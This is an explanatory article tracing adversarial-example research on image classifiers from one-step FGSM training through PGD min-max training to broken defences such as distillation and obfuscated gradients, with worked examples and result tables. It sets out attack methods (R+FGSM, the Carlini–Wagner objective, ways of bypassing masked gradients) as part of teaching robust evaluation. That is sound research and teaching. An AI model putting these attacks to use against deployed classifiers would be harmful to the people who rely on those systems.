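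Kurakin and colleagues found that multi-step adversarial examples transferred between networks less often than one-step examples. Of the one-step FGSM examples that fooled one ordinary network, 47% to 59% also fooled another, compared with 9% to 15% of multi-step examples aimed at the least likely class. The multi-step attacks that defeated their defence therefore seemed to need access to the network itself, and the researchers concluded that the defence gave indirect protection against black-box attackers, who lack that access.

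### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, the network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of adversarial images with ε = 8. The attack was making images easier for the network to classify, which should have made anyone who relied on FGSM as a test doubt it.

They called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the pattern it adds to an image depends on that label. One step produces a simple, predictable pattern, and the network can learn to recognise the label from it. The effect disappeared when they used the least likely class instead, or when they used several steps, which produce more varied patterns. They recommended that evaluators replace the correct label with the network's own prediction.

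Researchers had not noticed label leaking on MNIST because it was rare there. When Kurakin and colleagues retested the network from 2014, they found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, far too few to raise its accuracy under attack above its clean accuracy.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes the explanation. Its experiments produced the same effect without using correct labels to make the examples. They also showed that, for some small budgets, the loss gradients at clean and adversarial images pointed in slightly opposite directions, so a step that appeared to raise the loss could lower it. On this account, the effect doesn't require label information to leak, because one-step training has made the gradient unreliable for the attacker.

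### Gradient masking

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. The model still has adversarial examples, but they are hard to find by following its own gradients. An attacker can find them by computing gradients on a substitute model instead.

The same work found signs of masking in an MNIST network trained on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15. A direct FGSM attack with ε = 0.4 fooled the network 43.29% of the time, while examples transferred from a substitute model fooled it 71.25% of the time. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as an outsider, so the direct attack was not making good use of that access. Training with ε = 0.3 seemed to remove the problem, and the researchers concluded that masking came from training against changes that were too small.

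That conclusion did not hold up. Tramèr and colleagues trained several MNIST networks with ε = 0.3, and one of them misclassified 3.7% of FGSM examples made with its own gradients but 29.3% of those made with another network. The 2014 results had already shown a smaller gap in the same direction. The adversarially trained maxout network had 17.9% error on its own FGSM examples and 19.6% on examples made with the original network.

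Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to the training objective. One-step training minimises the loss only at the point the one-step attack produces, so the objective does not distinguish between two outcomes. The network can become robust, with low loss everywhere within the budget. Or its loss can curve so sharply near each training image that the gradient there directs the attack to a harmless point, while the loss elsewhere within the budget remains high.

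For example, a model might have a loss of 0.2 on an input with a single value. The loss rises slightly just to the left of that value, so a one-step attacker moves left by the full ε. But the loss soon falls again, and it is only 0.1 where the attacker ends up. To the right, the loss dips briefly and then climbs to 3, but the attacker can't tell this from the gradient at the starting point.

Tramèr and colleagues tested which of the two had happened on ImageNet by comparing the loss from a one-step attack with the loss from a strong multi-step attack. The one-step attack reached 19% of the stronger attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3 network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network from Kurakin and colleagues. The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, but they pointed in poor directions for an attack. Examples made with the trained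 network were also easier for undefended networks to classify, so training had weakened the attack itself rather than only teaching the network to recognise it.

This suggested a simple way round the defence, which Tramèr and colleagues called R+FGSM. The attacker first takes a small random step and computes the gradient from there:

x′ = x + α sign(random noise)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y))

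With α equal to half of ε, the total change stays within the budget, and the attacker still computes only one gradient. Against the adversarially trained Inception v3, the random step raised the error from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack that took two gradient steps reached only 58.3%. Near the original images, this network's gradients were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples.

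The network was also vulnerable to attackers without access to its internals. Kurakin and colleagues had hoped it would be safe from them because multi-step examples transfer poorly, but an attacker can also make one-step examples with an undefended network and transfer them. The most successful transferred attack caused 40.8% error, compared with 26.6% for the direct one-step attack.

An obvious remedy was to train on R+FGSM examples. A network trained this way on MNIST correctly classified over 90% of R+FGSM examples, but only 18% of examples made with 20 steps of PGD. But in 2020, other researchers made one-step training with a random start work much better.

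### Borrowing examples from other models

One-step training goes wrong because the network influences the attack it trains on. In ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues reduced that influence by generating some of the adversarial examples with other pretrained, fixed networks. Each training batch used examples from either the current network or one of the fixed ones. The current network could not weaken the fixed networks' examples, so it had to learn to classify them. This method can also save computation, since developers can compute the fixed networks' gradients once, before training starts.

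For ImageNet, they trained one Inception v3 network with two fixed networks, another with three, and the larger Inception-ResNet v2 with two. They then made attacks with three other networks not used in training, using each separately and all three together. Combining these four sources with five attack methods gave 20 attacks. The last column shows the error under the most successful attack, at a budget of 16/256.

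| Network and training | Error on clean images | Error under direct one-step attack | Highest error under transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
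| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Training on adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks lowered the error under transferred attacks by about seven points but raised it by 0.4 to 2.2 points on clean images. Adding a third fixed network barely helped against transferred attacks and made the model much less resistant to direct ones. Tramèr and colleagues inferred that generating attacks separately from the network being trained mattered more than variety. Gradient masking declined but did not disappear. On Inception v3, the one-step attack produced 13% or 18% of the loss that the stronger attack did, up from 7%. Attackers with full access to the model who used several steps, or a random first step, succeeded about as often as before.

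The method did well in a public contest at the 2017 NIPS conference, where entrants submitted either attacks or defences for ImageNet pictures. Each defence's score was its average accuracy against all the attacks. The Inception-ResNet network came first among 70 entries in the opening round with 95.3%, and after the researchers released it, most of the final entries built on it. The eventual winner, which added a step to clean the image, also averaged 95.3%, even though its accuracy fell to 11.8% against some attacks. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy altered images at random before passing them to the released network, and its accuracy never fell below 53.6%.

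Protection against transferred examples lasts only until attackers get better at transferring them. By April 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues added a note to their paper, better transfer methods had cut the accuracy of their most robust ImageNet network to 22%. Other researchers had also succeeded in training on multi-step attacks at ImageNet scale.

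## Training against the worst case, 2017

One-step training failed because a network could satisfy the training objective by making the attack weak. In June 2017, Mądry and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began by defining the property that a robust model should have, then looked for an attack strong enough to train a network towards it. They chose PGD, and training on PGD examples became the standard form of adversarial training.

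### The min-max objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on inputs as they come. Mądry and colleagues instead minimise the average of the highest loss that an attacker can cause on each input:

min_θ ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E[ max_{δ ∈ Δ} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over all the inputs the model might receive and their labels, and Δ is again the set of permitted changes. The attacker chooses δ separately for each input and already knows θ, so the formula describes a white-box attack.

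The formula contains one optimisation problem inside another. The attacker's task is the inner problem, which is to find the permitted change that raises the loss most while the parameters stay fixed. Training addresses the outer problem, which is to find parameters that keep the loss low even under the best attack. FGSM is a rough solution to the inner problem and is exact only where the loss is linear.

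A low value of ρ(θ) would guarantee that no attack method could fool the classifier on more than a small share of inputs. When a classifier picks a wrong class, it gives the correct one a probability of at most 1/2, so its cross-entropy loss on that input is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. If ρ(θ) were 0.07, attackers could therefore fool the classifier on at most about 10% of inputs (0.07 divided by 0.693).

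Nobody can compute ρ for a deep network, though. The loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and an attack may miss the highest. The average also covers inputs the developers have never seen, so they have to use the average over the training set instead. They therefore minimise the loss that one attack causes on the training images, and the guarantee doesn't apply to that loss.

The min-max idea goes back to Wald, and groups led by Ruitong Huang and Uri Shaham had already applied it to deep networks in 2015. Both considered the inner problem hard and settled for a single step. Shaham's group tested only against FGSM and reported 70% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.7, although no classifier can be robust at budgets above 0.5.

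### Projected gradient descent

PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient before each one, so it can follow the loss where it curves. Adversarial training with PGD works as follows:

```
for each batch of training examples:
    for each example (x, y) in the batch:
        δ ← random change, every entry between −ε and ε
        repeat K times:
            g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the input
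            δ ← δ + α · sign(g)                  (step uphill)
            δ ← δ with every entry cut back to [−ε, ε]   (projection)
            δ ← δ adjusted so that x + δ is a valid image
    θ ← θ − η · average gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
```

The attack is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. Projection means moving to the nearest permitted point, which under a maximum-norm budget only requires cutting back each entry that has gone too far. For example, with a budget of 8, a red value of 120 can range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the step size is 2, a positive gradient moves it to 127. If the gradient is still positive, the next step takes it to 129, and projection cuts it back to 128. If the gradient there is negative, the following step takes it to 126.

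For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. For CIFAR-10, they used 7 steps of 2 with ε = 8, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255. They ran each attack from only one random start per pass through the data, since the next pass would choose a new one anyway. Unlike Goodfellow and colleagues, who gave equal weight to clean and adversarial images, they replaced every training image with its adversarial version.

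### One training step by hand

A linear classifier with two inputs is small enough that one round of attack and training can be worked out exactly. Suppose the weights are w = (2, −1) with no offset, the input is x = (0.5, 0.2), the label is +1 and ε is 0.1. The margin is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8.

The attacker lowers the first input because its weight is positive and raises the second because its weight is negative. The worst perturbation is therefore (−0.1, +0.1), which moves the input to (0.4, 0.3) and cuts the margin to 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.5. PGD would end at the same point, since the signs of the gradient never change in a linear model.

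The trainer now takes a gradient step on the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−margin)). For a label of +1, a step of size 1 adds the input to the weights, multiplied by 1/(1 + exp(margin)). At the attacked input that factor is 1/(1 + exp(0.5)) = 0.378, so the new weights are

(2 + 0.378 × 0.4, −1 + 0.378 × 0.3) = (2.151, −0.887)

An ordinary training step would use the clean input, which has a margin of 0.8. The factor would be 0.310, and the weights would become (2.155, −0.938). After either step, the attacker can cut the new margin by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

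| | Margin on the clean input | Attacker's cut | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| After a step at the attacked input | 0.898 | 0.304 | 0.594 |
| After a step at the clean input | 0.890 | 0.309 | 0.581 |

The step at the attacked input does better for two reasons. The loss is higher there, so the trainer takes a larger step. The attacked input also has a larger second entry, so the step shrinks the negative weight more, which leaves the attacker less total weight to exploit. The advantage is only about 0.014 after one step, but training repeats the step many thousands of times.

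### What Danskin's theorem permits

The trainer in this example treated the attack as fixed, even though the attacker would respond to the new weights. That did no harm because the new weights had the same signs as the old ones, so the worst perturbation stayed the same. In a deep network, the worst perturbation changes whenever the parameters do, and it isn't obvious that a training step computed with the old perturbation lowers the worst-case loss.

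Mądry and colleagues justified the step with a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. For a single example, write the worst-case loss as

φ(θ) = max_{δ ∈ Δ} L(θ, x + δ, y)

Suppose that Δ is closed and bounded, that the gradient of L with respect to θ exists and varies continuously, and that exactly one perturbation δ* gives the highest loss. Then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The trainer can find the worst perturbation, δ*, hold it fixed and compute an ordinary gradient there. Because the loss peaks at δ*, small changes in δ* have no first-order effect on the loss.

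Real networks don't meet these assumptions. Rectified linear units and max-pooling units, which output the largest of several values, create kinks in the loss where it has no gradient. Mądry and colleagues did not expect this to matter, because a network will almost never land on a kink. A bigger problem is that PGD finds a local peak, which may not be the highest. They argued that the theorem still applies if Δ is restricted to a region where that peak is the highest. This is correct, but it shows only that the training step makes progress against attacks in that region.

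The uniqueness assumption caused an outright error. When several perturbations tie for the highest loss, the theorem gives the rate at which φ changes as θ moves in a direction h:

φ′(θ; h) = max over all tied δ* of h · ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

A step therefore lowers the worst-case loss only if it lowers the loss at every perturbation tied for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that a step computed at any one of these perturbations lowers the worst-case loss. They showed that moving along the gradient raises it, then assumed that moving the opposite way lowers it. In 2023, *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* gave a counterexample in which the step raises the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate.

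Suppose, for example, that a model has two parameters and that perturbations A and B cause equal loss, with gradients (2, 1) at A and (−2, 1) at B. A step against A's gradient, with a step size of 0.1, changes the parameters by (−0.2, −0.1). To a first approximation, the loss at A falls by 0.5 but the loss at B rises by 0.3, so the attacker switches to B. A step of the same size against the average of the two gradients, (0, 1), lowers both losses by 0.1.

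*Finding Actual Descent Directions* proposes a training method based on this idea, which combines several adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network, gained robustness faster early in training with this method than with PGD training. PGD training still worked better in the usual networks, which have rectified linear units and batch normalisation, and according to the paper, current theory can't explain why. The case for PGD training therefore rests mainly on experiment. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily throughout training, as one would hope if the steps were usually good.

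Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that, for linear classifiers, treating the attack as fixed can also go wrong over many rounds. Suppose a feature averages +0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other, and ε is 0.1. If the classifier gives this feature a positive weight, the attacker subtracts 0.1 from it in the positive class and adds 0.1 in the negative class, which swaps the two averages. A classifier retrained on the attacked data then gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker reverses direction, the next classifier flips the weight back, and with enough such features the process never settles. Minimising the worst-case loss directly, with the formula for the best attack built in, gives these features a weight of zero.

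The proof doesn't apply directly to Mądry and colleagues' algorithm, because it assumes that the defender retrains fully between attacks, whereas they attacked again after every small parameter step. But it shows that alternating between attack and defence is not the same as solving the min-max problem, even for a model whose inner problem can be solved exactly.

### 100,000 starts per image

This form of adversarial training depends on how close PGD comes to the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues took five test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD on each image from 100,000 random starting points within the budget, continuing until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one.

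The runs ended in many different places. Two end points were about as far apart as two random points in the permitted region, and their directions from the original image were nearly at right angles. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between them, so they were separate peaks. Yet the peaks for any one image had similar heights, and none of the 100,000 runs reached one far higher than the rest. The peaks were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

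Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss, would find much better perturbations than PGD does. If the conjecture holds, a network that withstands PGD withstands all first-order attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a cipher only needs to resist attackers with realistic computing power. The cryptographic standard is stricter, because cryptographers usually limit only the attacker's computing time, while the conjecture limits the method.

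The experiment could also have missed a high, narrow peak, even with 100,000 runs, because repeating PGD finds only the peaks that PGD can reach. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that such peaks might exist.

For small networks, other researchers could check how many vulnerable images PGD missed. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turned the search for an adversarial example into a problem that a solver can settle exactly, by finding an example or proving that none exists. They applied this to a PGD-trained MNIST network with two layers of 200 units, at ε = 0.1. PGD fooled the network on 9.03% of the 10,000 test images, while the exact method showed that 9.74% were vulnerable. PGD had missed 71 images, a fairly small error.

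PGD missed more adversarial examples at larger budgets. When it attacked a network trained by another method at ε = 0.4, it found adversarial examples for 39.22% of images, although 48.98% had them. The misses were concentrated among images whose nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the budget.

### Results and the size of the network

Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network correctly classified 98.8% of clean digits. These are its results at ε = 0.3:

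| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 random starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 random starts | 89.3% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 random starts, transferred from a separately trained copy | 95.7% |

An ordinary network of the same design scored 99.2% on clean digits and 6.4% under FGSM. The defended network's accuracy fell by nearly three points when the 40-step attack ran from 20 starting points instead of one. If every run had reached the same loss, the extra starts would not have helped the attacker. The peaks are similar, but they differ enough to determine whether the network classifies a borderline digit correctly.

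On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, even the best network misclassified more than half of the test images under 20 steps of PGD. Mądry and colleagues called this level of robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory". They trained two sizes of network, the larger with layers ten times as wide, in three ways each. The last column gives the average loss on the training examples, which for PGD training are the attacked images.

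| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.0036 |
| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.0037 |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0056 |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

FGSM training gave no protection against PGD. Because of label leaking, both FGSM-trained networks were more accurate on images attacked with FGSM than on clean ones. At much smaller perturbation budgets, the loss is close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD, so training on FGSM examples is reasonable.

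Mądry and colleagues explained the need for larger networks geometrically. A robust classifier has to give one answer throughout a small box around each data point. A straight line that separates two groups of points may still cut through some of their boxes. A boundary that avoids all the boxes has to bend more, and a network needs more capacity, meaning more units and parameters, to represent it.

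They tested this on MNIST with a tiny network and versions up to 16 times as large. The tiny network had layers of 2 and 4 filters (small pattern detectors that scan the image) and a layer of 64 units. Small networks that could learn to read clean digits gave the same answer for every image when trained on PGD examples. Larger ones learned to resist the attack. These results made it more plausible that multi-step training had failed on ImageNet because the networks lacked capacity, as Kurakin and colleagues had guessed.

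Network capacity explains only part of the CIFAR-10 results. Widening the network cut its loss on attacked training images about fiftyfold, from 1.11 to 0.0218, but raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 2.1 points. Every misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.693, so a mean loss of 0.0218 means the wide network misclassified at most 3.1% of the attacked training images. It misclassified 50% of the test images under the same 7-step attack used on the training images.

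So the wide network had almost solved the problem it was trained on. Most of its failures came from generalizing poorly from training images to new ones, which a better attack during training would not obviously fix. Mądry and colleagues recommended still larger networks, but these figures suggest that the amount of training data mattered at least as much.

### Beyond the trained budget

The MNIST network's accuracy collapsed when the attacker could change each pixel by slightly more than the 0.3 allowed in training. To find out why, Mądry and colleagues examined the network's parameters. The first layer had 32 filters, but the network used only three, each of which responded to one pixel at a time. Each filter's output was zero until the pixel's brightness passed a threshold, then rose with the brightness.

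With a threshold of 0.35, for example, brightening a black pixel by 0.3 does not change the filter's output, but brightening it by 0.4 does. The network had learned a shortcut much like rounding each pixel to 0 or 1. Mądry and colleagues also built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled it on every test image, so the thresholds alone did not explain the robustness. On CIFAR-10, where intermediate colours are common, accuracy declined more gradually as the allowed perturbation grew.

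Raising the training budget did not extend the protection. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes retraining the MNIST network with budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, and training failed at every budget above 0.3. The paper calls this understandable, since changes that large are plainly visible. But visibility can't be the whole explanation at 0.4, because another training method achieved some robustness there where PGD training failed. Tjeng and colleagues tested a network at that budget that had been trained to minimise a provable upper limit on the loss, and it resisted every permitted change on 51% of test digits.

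The thresholds also misled the researchers about Euclidean attacks. In the first version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues reported that the MNIST network stayed fairly accurate under a Euclidean budget of 4.5, which is enough to turn 20 black pixels completely white, though it had trained only against maximum-norm attacks. They withdrew the claim in a later version. PGD had failed because the thresholds masked the gradient, and an attack that used only the network's answers showed that the network was far more fragile. It still resisted Euclidean attacks better than an ordinary network did. So PGD training does not always prevent gradient masking, and masking can appear under one kind of budget while PGD works well under another.

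### The public challenge

Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to break their networks, which few designers of defences had done. For its *mnist challenge* (2017), MadryLab released the training code and network design but kept the trained parameters secret. It also published a cryptographic fingerprint of the parameter file so that anyone could later check that the lab had not swapped it. Entrants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 test digits, changing no pixel by more than 0.3, and the lab ranked the entries by how far they lowered the network's accuracy. MadryLab's *cifar10 challenge* (2017) followed the same rules with a pixel limit of 8/255.

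While the parameters were secret, the best MNIST entry used AdvGAN, which trains one neural network to produce perturbations against another. It reduced accuracy to 92.76%. The runner-up, by Florian Tramèr, reduced accuracy to 93.54% with PGD examples made on three adversarially trained copies of the network. On CIFAR-10, no outside entry appeared on the leaderboard, and the lab's own transferred PGD attack stayed in first place, reducing accuracy to 63.39%.

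The lab released the MNIST parameters in October 2017 and the CIFAR-10 parameters in December, and opened new leaderboards for white-box attacks. PGD with 100 steps and 50 random starts immediately reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 89.62%, and 20-step PGD reduced the CIFAR-10 network's to 47.04%. Keeping the parameters secret had therefore raised measured accuracy under attack by about 3 points on MNIST and 16 on CIFAR-10.

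These leaderboards tested the conjecture about first-order attacks for years. When the lab stopped accepting entries in May 2022, the best attack on the MNIST network had lowered its accuracy to 88.00%. After almost five years of work, that attack fooled the network on only about 160 more digits than the opening PGD attack. Another entry, Square Attack, makes random changes without using gradients, and it lowered accuracy to 88.25%. If masked gradients had been concealing the network's weaknesses under this budget, such an attack should have done much better than PGD.

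On CIFAR-10 the margin was somewhat larger. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, reduced accuracy to 44.03%, three points lower than the opening attack did. Their method is still a form of PGD, but it aims at each wrong class in turn rather than only raising the loss on the correct one. The conjecture was therefore nearly true for these two networks, if "PGD" includes a good choice of what to maximise. That choice matters more on some other defended networks. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared several losses on a range of models and found none that was reliable on its own.

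## Failed defences and new rules for testing, 2016 to 2021

Mądry and colleagues' networks were unusual in withstanding years of attack. Most other defences proposed in this period failed soon after publication, usually because their designers had tested them with attacks that were unlikely to work on them. These failures led researchers to agree on rules for what counts as evidence of robustness.

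### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a technique for training a small network to imitate a large one. It relies on the softmax, the last step in a classifier, which turns the class scores z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_k / T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Scores of 5 and 0 give probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7% at T = 1, but 51.2% and 48.8% at T = 100.

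Defensive distillation starts by training a network at a high temperature and recording its probabilities for every training image. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1". A second network of the same design then learns to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature. The developer sets the temperature back to 1 before deploying the second network.

Papernot and colleagues showed that, for given scores, a higher temperature T makes the probabilities less sensitive to changes in the input. They expected the second network to keep this low sensitivity after T returned to 1. They tested the defence with an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. At T = 100, distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, with little effect on clean accuracy. They also reported that the gradients attackers rely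 on had shrunk by factors of up to 10³⁰, and took this as further evidence of robustness.

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner gave a different explanation in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The argument about sensitivity assumed that the scores stayed fixed, but training changed them. Because the softmax divided every score by 100, the network learned to produce scores about 100 times larger. The sum of the scores' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

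At T = 1, scores that would have been 5 and 0 are then 500 and 0. The second class has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using standard 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss also rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. Dividing the scores by T again was enough to make L-BFGS work. (FGSM still failed after this correction, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.)

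### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner's own attack avoids the problem by working with the scores directly. To make a network give the wrong label t, it solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

As in the L-BFGS attack, the first term keeps the change small, and the attacker has to search for a suitable c. The function f compares the score for t with the highest score for any other class and reaches zero when the two scores are equal. Setting κ above zero makes the attack continue until the network is confident in the wrong answer.

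They chose f after comparing seven candidates. With the cross-entropy loss, a common choice at the time, the changes to MNIST digits were about a quarter larger than with f. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss was also roughly 500,000 times steeper at the adversarial example than at the original image, so no single value of c suited the whole search. The scores change almost linearly between the two images, which makes c much easier to set.

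The attack fooled distilled networks on every test image. Because it may change an image as much as it needs to, the size of the changes is a better measure of the defence than the success rate. When the target was a randomly chosen wrong label, distillation raised the average Euclidean change from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. This was some protection, but far less than the near-immunity that the first tests had suggested.

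Testing the distilled network on adversarial examples made for an ordinary network would have been simpler and would also have exposed the weakness. Examples that the ordinary network misclassified with high confidence often fooled the distilled network too, and making them required no knowledge of distillation.

### Ten ways to detect adversarial examples

Because classifying adversarial examples correctly was proving difficult, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such methods from seven papers. Six did much worse than believed even when the attacker did not know there was a detector. All ten failed when the attacker knew the detector and designed the attack to fool both it and the classifier.

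One method resembled adversarial training. Its designers added an eleventh class to the ten digits and trained the network to put adversarial examples in it. The network detected 98.5% of the examples that Carlini and Wagner had made against the undefended version. When they attacked the new network directly, they succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger than before. The network had learned to recognise the examples it was shown, but they could still find others that it missed.

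The most effective detector ran the network repeatedly while switching off units at random, and rejected an image if the answers varied too much. It caught 95% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 when the attacker was unaware of it. It still caught 60% of the examples in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it, and if they had stopped there, they would have reported a fairly good defence. They then realised that their objective was hard to optimise and replaced it, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time. It needed changes about five times as large as on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, but they were still invisible.

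### Obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference, that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Covering every such paper made it harder to accuse the researchers of picking weak defences. They left out two defences with proofs, as well as ensemble adversarial training, whose designers claimed only black-box robustness. One of the nine papers described a method for detecting adversarial examples that its authors had not intended as a defence.

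Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients. This is gradient masking that results from how a defence is built, whereas in one-step adversarial training the network learns to mask its gradients. Athalye and colleagues distinguished three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step in the defence has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the brightness to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran such defences as designed, but computed the gradient as if the step with no useful derivative were a similar, smooth function.

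Stochastic gradients occur when a defence makes random choices, such as how much to resize each image. A gradient computed for one random choice may be misleading for the next, so the attacker averages gradients over many choices. The designers of the resizing defence had dismissed attacks over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". Averaging reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

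Vanishing and exploding gradients are typical of defences that run a network many times in succession, often to clean an image before classifying it. As the gradient passes back through every run, it shrinks towards zero or grows out of control. An attacker can avoid this by approximating the whole cleaning process with something simpler.

These are the results for all nine, using white-box attacks within the kind of budget each paper had set:

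| Method | Dataset | Gradient problem | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | shattered | 0% |
| Detection by distance to neighbouring inputs | CIFAR-10 | shattered | 5% |
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding the image | ImageNet | shattered, some also stochastic | 0% |
| Switching off units at random | CIFAR-10 | stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | stochastic | 0% |
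| Moving the image towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | vanishing | 9% |
| Rebuilding the image with a generative network | MNIST | vanishing | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | none found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, half the usual budget | none found | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues counted six of the seven defences as completely defeated and the seventh, the generative network on MNIST, as partly defeated. Their classification became standard teaching, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) repeats it.

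### Why adversarial training held up

Athalye and colleagues could not disprove Mądry and colleagues' results. PGD training produces an ordinary network, with no random choices or extra steps that could obscure its gradients. The attacks were clearly working, since they fooled the network on more than half of the images. Mądry and colleagues had also run the tests that reveal obfuscated gradients.

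Cascade adversarial training, which trains a network partly on examples made with an earlier network, survived this scrutiny because its designers' claims were accurate, even though the defence was much weaker than PGD training. They had tested it with a strong attack and claimed only 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, where PGD training achieved over 70%.

Adding another defence to adversarial training could weaken it. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% for PGD training alone. The network had trained on a weak attack made for encoded images, so it never learned to resist a stronger one. In the original tests, examples transferred from another model had lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the direct attack had, which is a familiar sign of gradient masking.

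### Checks on an evaluation

In 2019 Carlini and colleagues turned this experience into a checklist. The group included Papernot, whose distillation defence had failed, and Mądry, whose defence had held up. Many of the checks compare two attacks, one of which should be stronger than the other. If the weaker attack does better, the stronger one is probably not working properly.

| Comparison | Result to expect |
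|---|---|
| Many gradient steps or one | Many steps fool the model more often |
| White-box or black-box attack | The white-box attack does better |
| Gradient attack or 10,000 random changes | Random changes succeed less often |
| Larger or smaller budget | The larger budget gives more successes |
| Very large budget | Accuracy falls to the level of guessing |
| Twice as many steps | The success rate stays the same, because the attack had already finished |

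The checklist also includes stating a precise threat model, reporting clean accuracy, and releasing code and trained models. Missing code had become a practical problem. Seven of the ten detection methods had come without it, and Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them.

Another recommendation is that evaluators who use several attacks should count an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack fools a model on 40 images out of 100 and another fools it on 40 different ones. The model's accuracy is 60% under each attack, and so is the average. But an attacker can try both attacks on every image, so its true accuracy is at most 20%.

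Above all, designers should test their defence with an adaptive attack, one made specifically for it. Carlini and colleagues say that testing against an attacker who does not know about the defence has very little value. Carlini and Wagner included such tests in 2017 only to show that some detectors failed even these. They later regretted not explaining this, because later papers cited their work to justify the practice.

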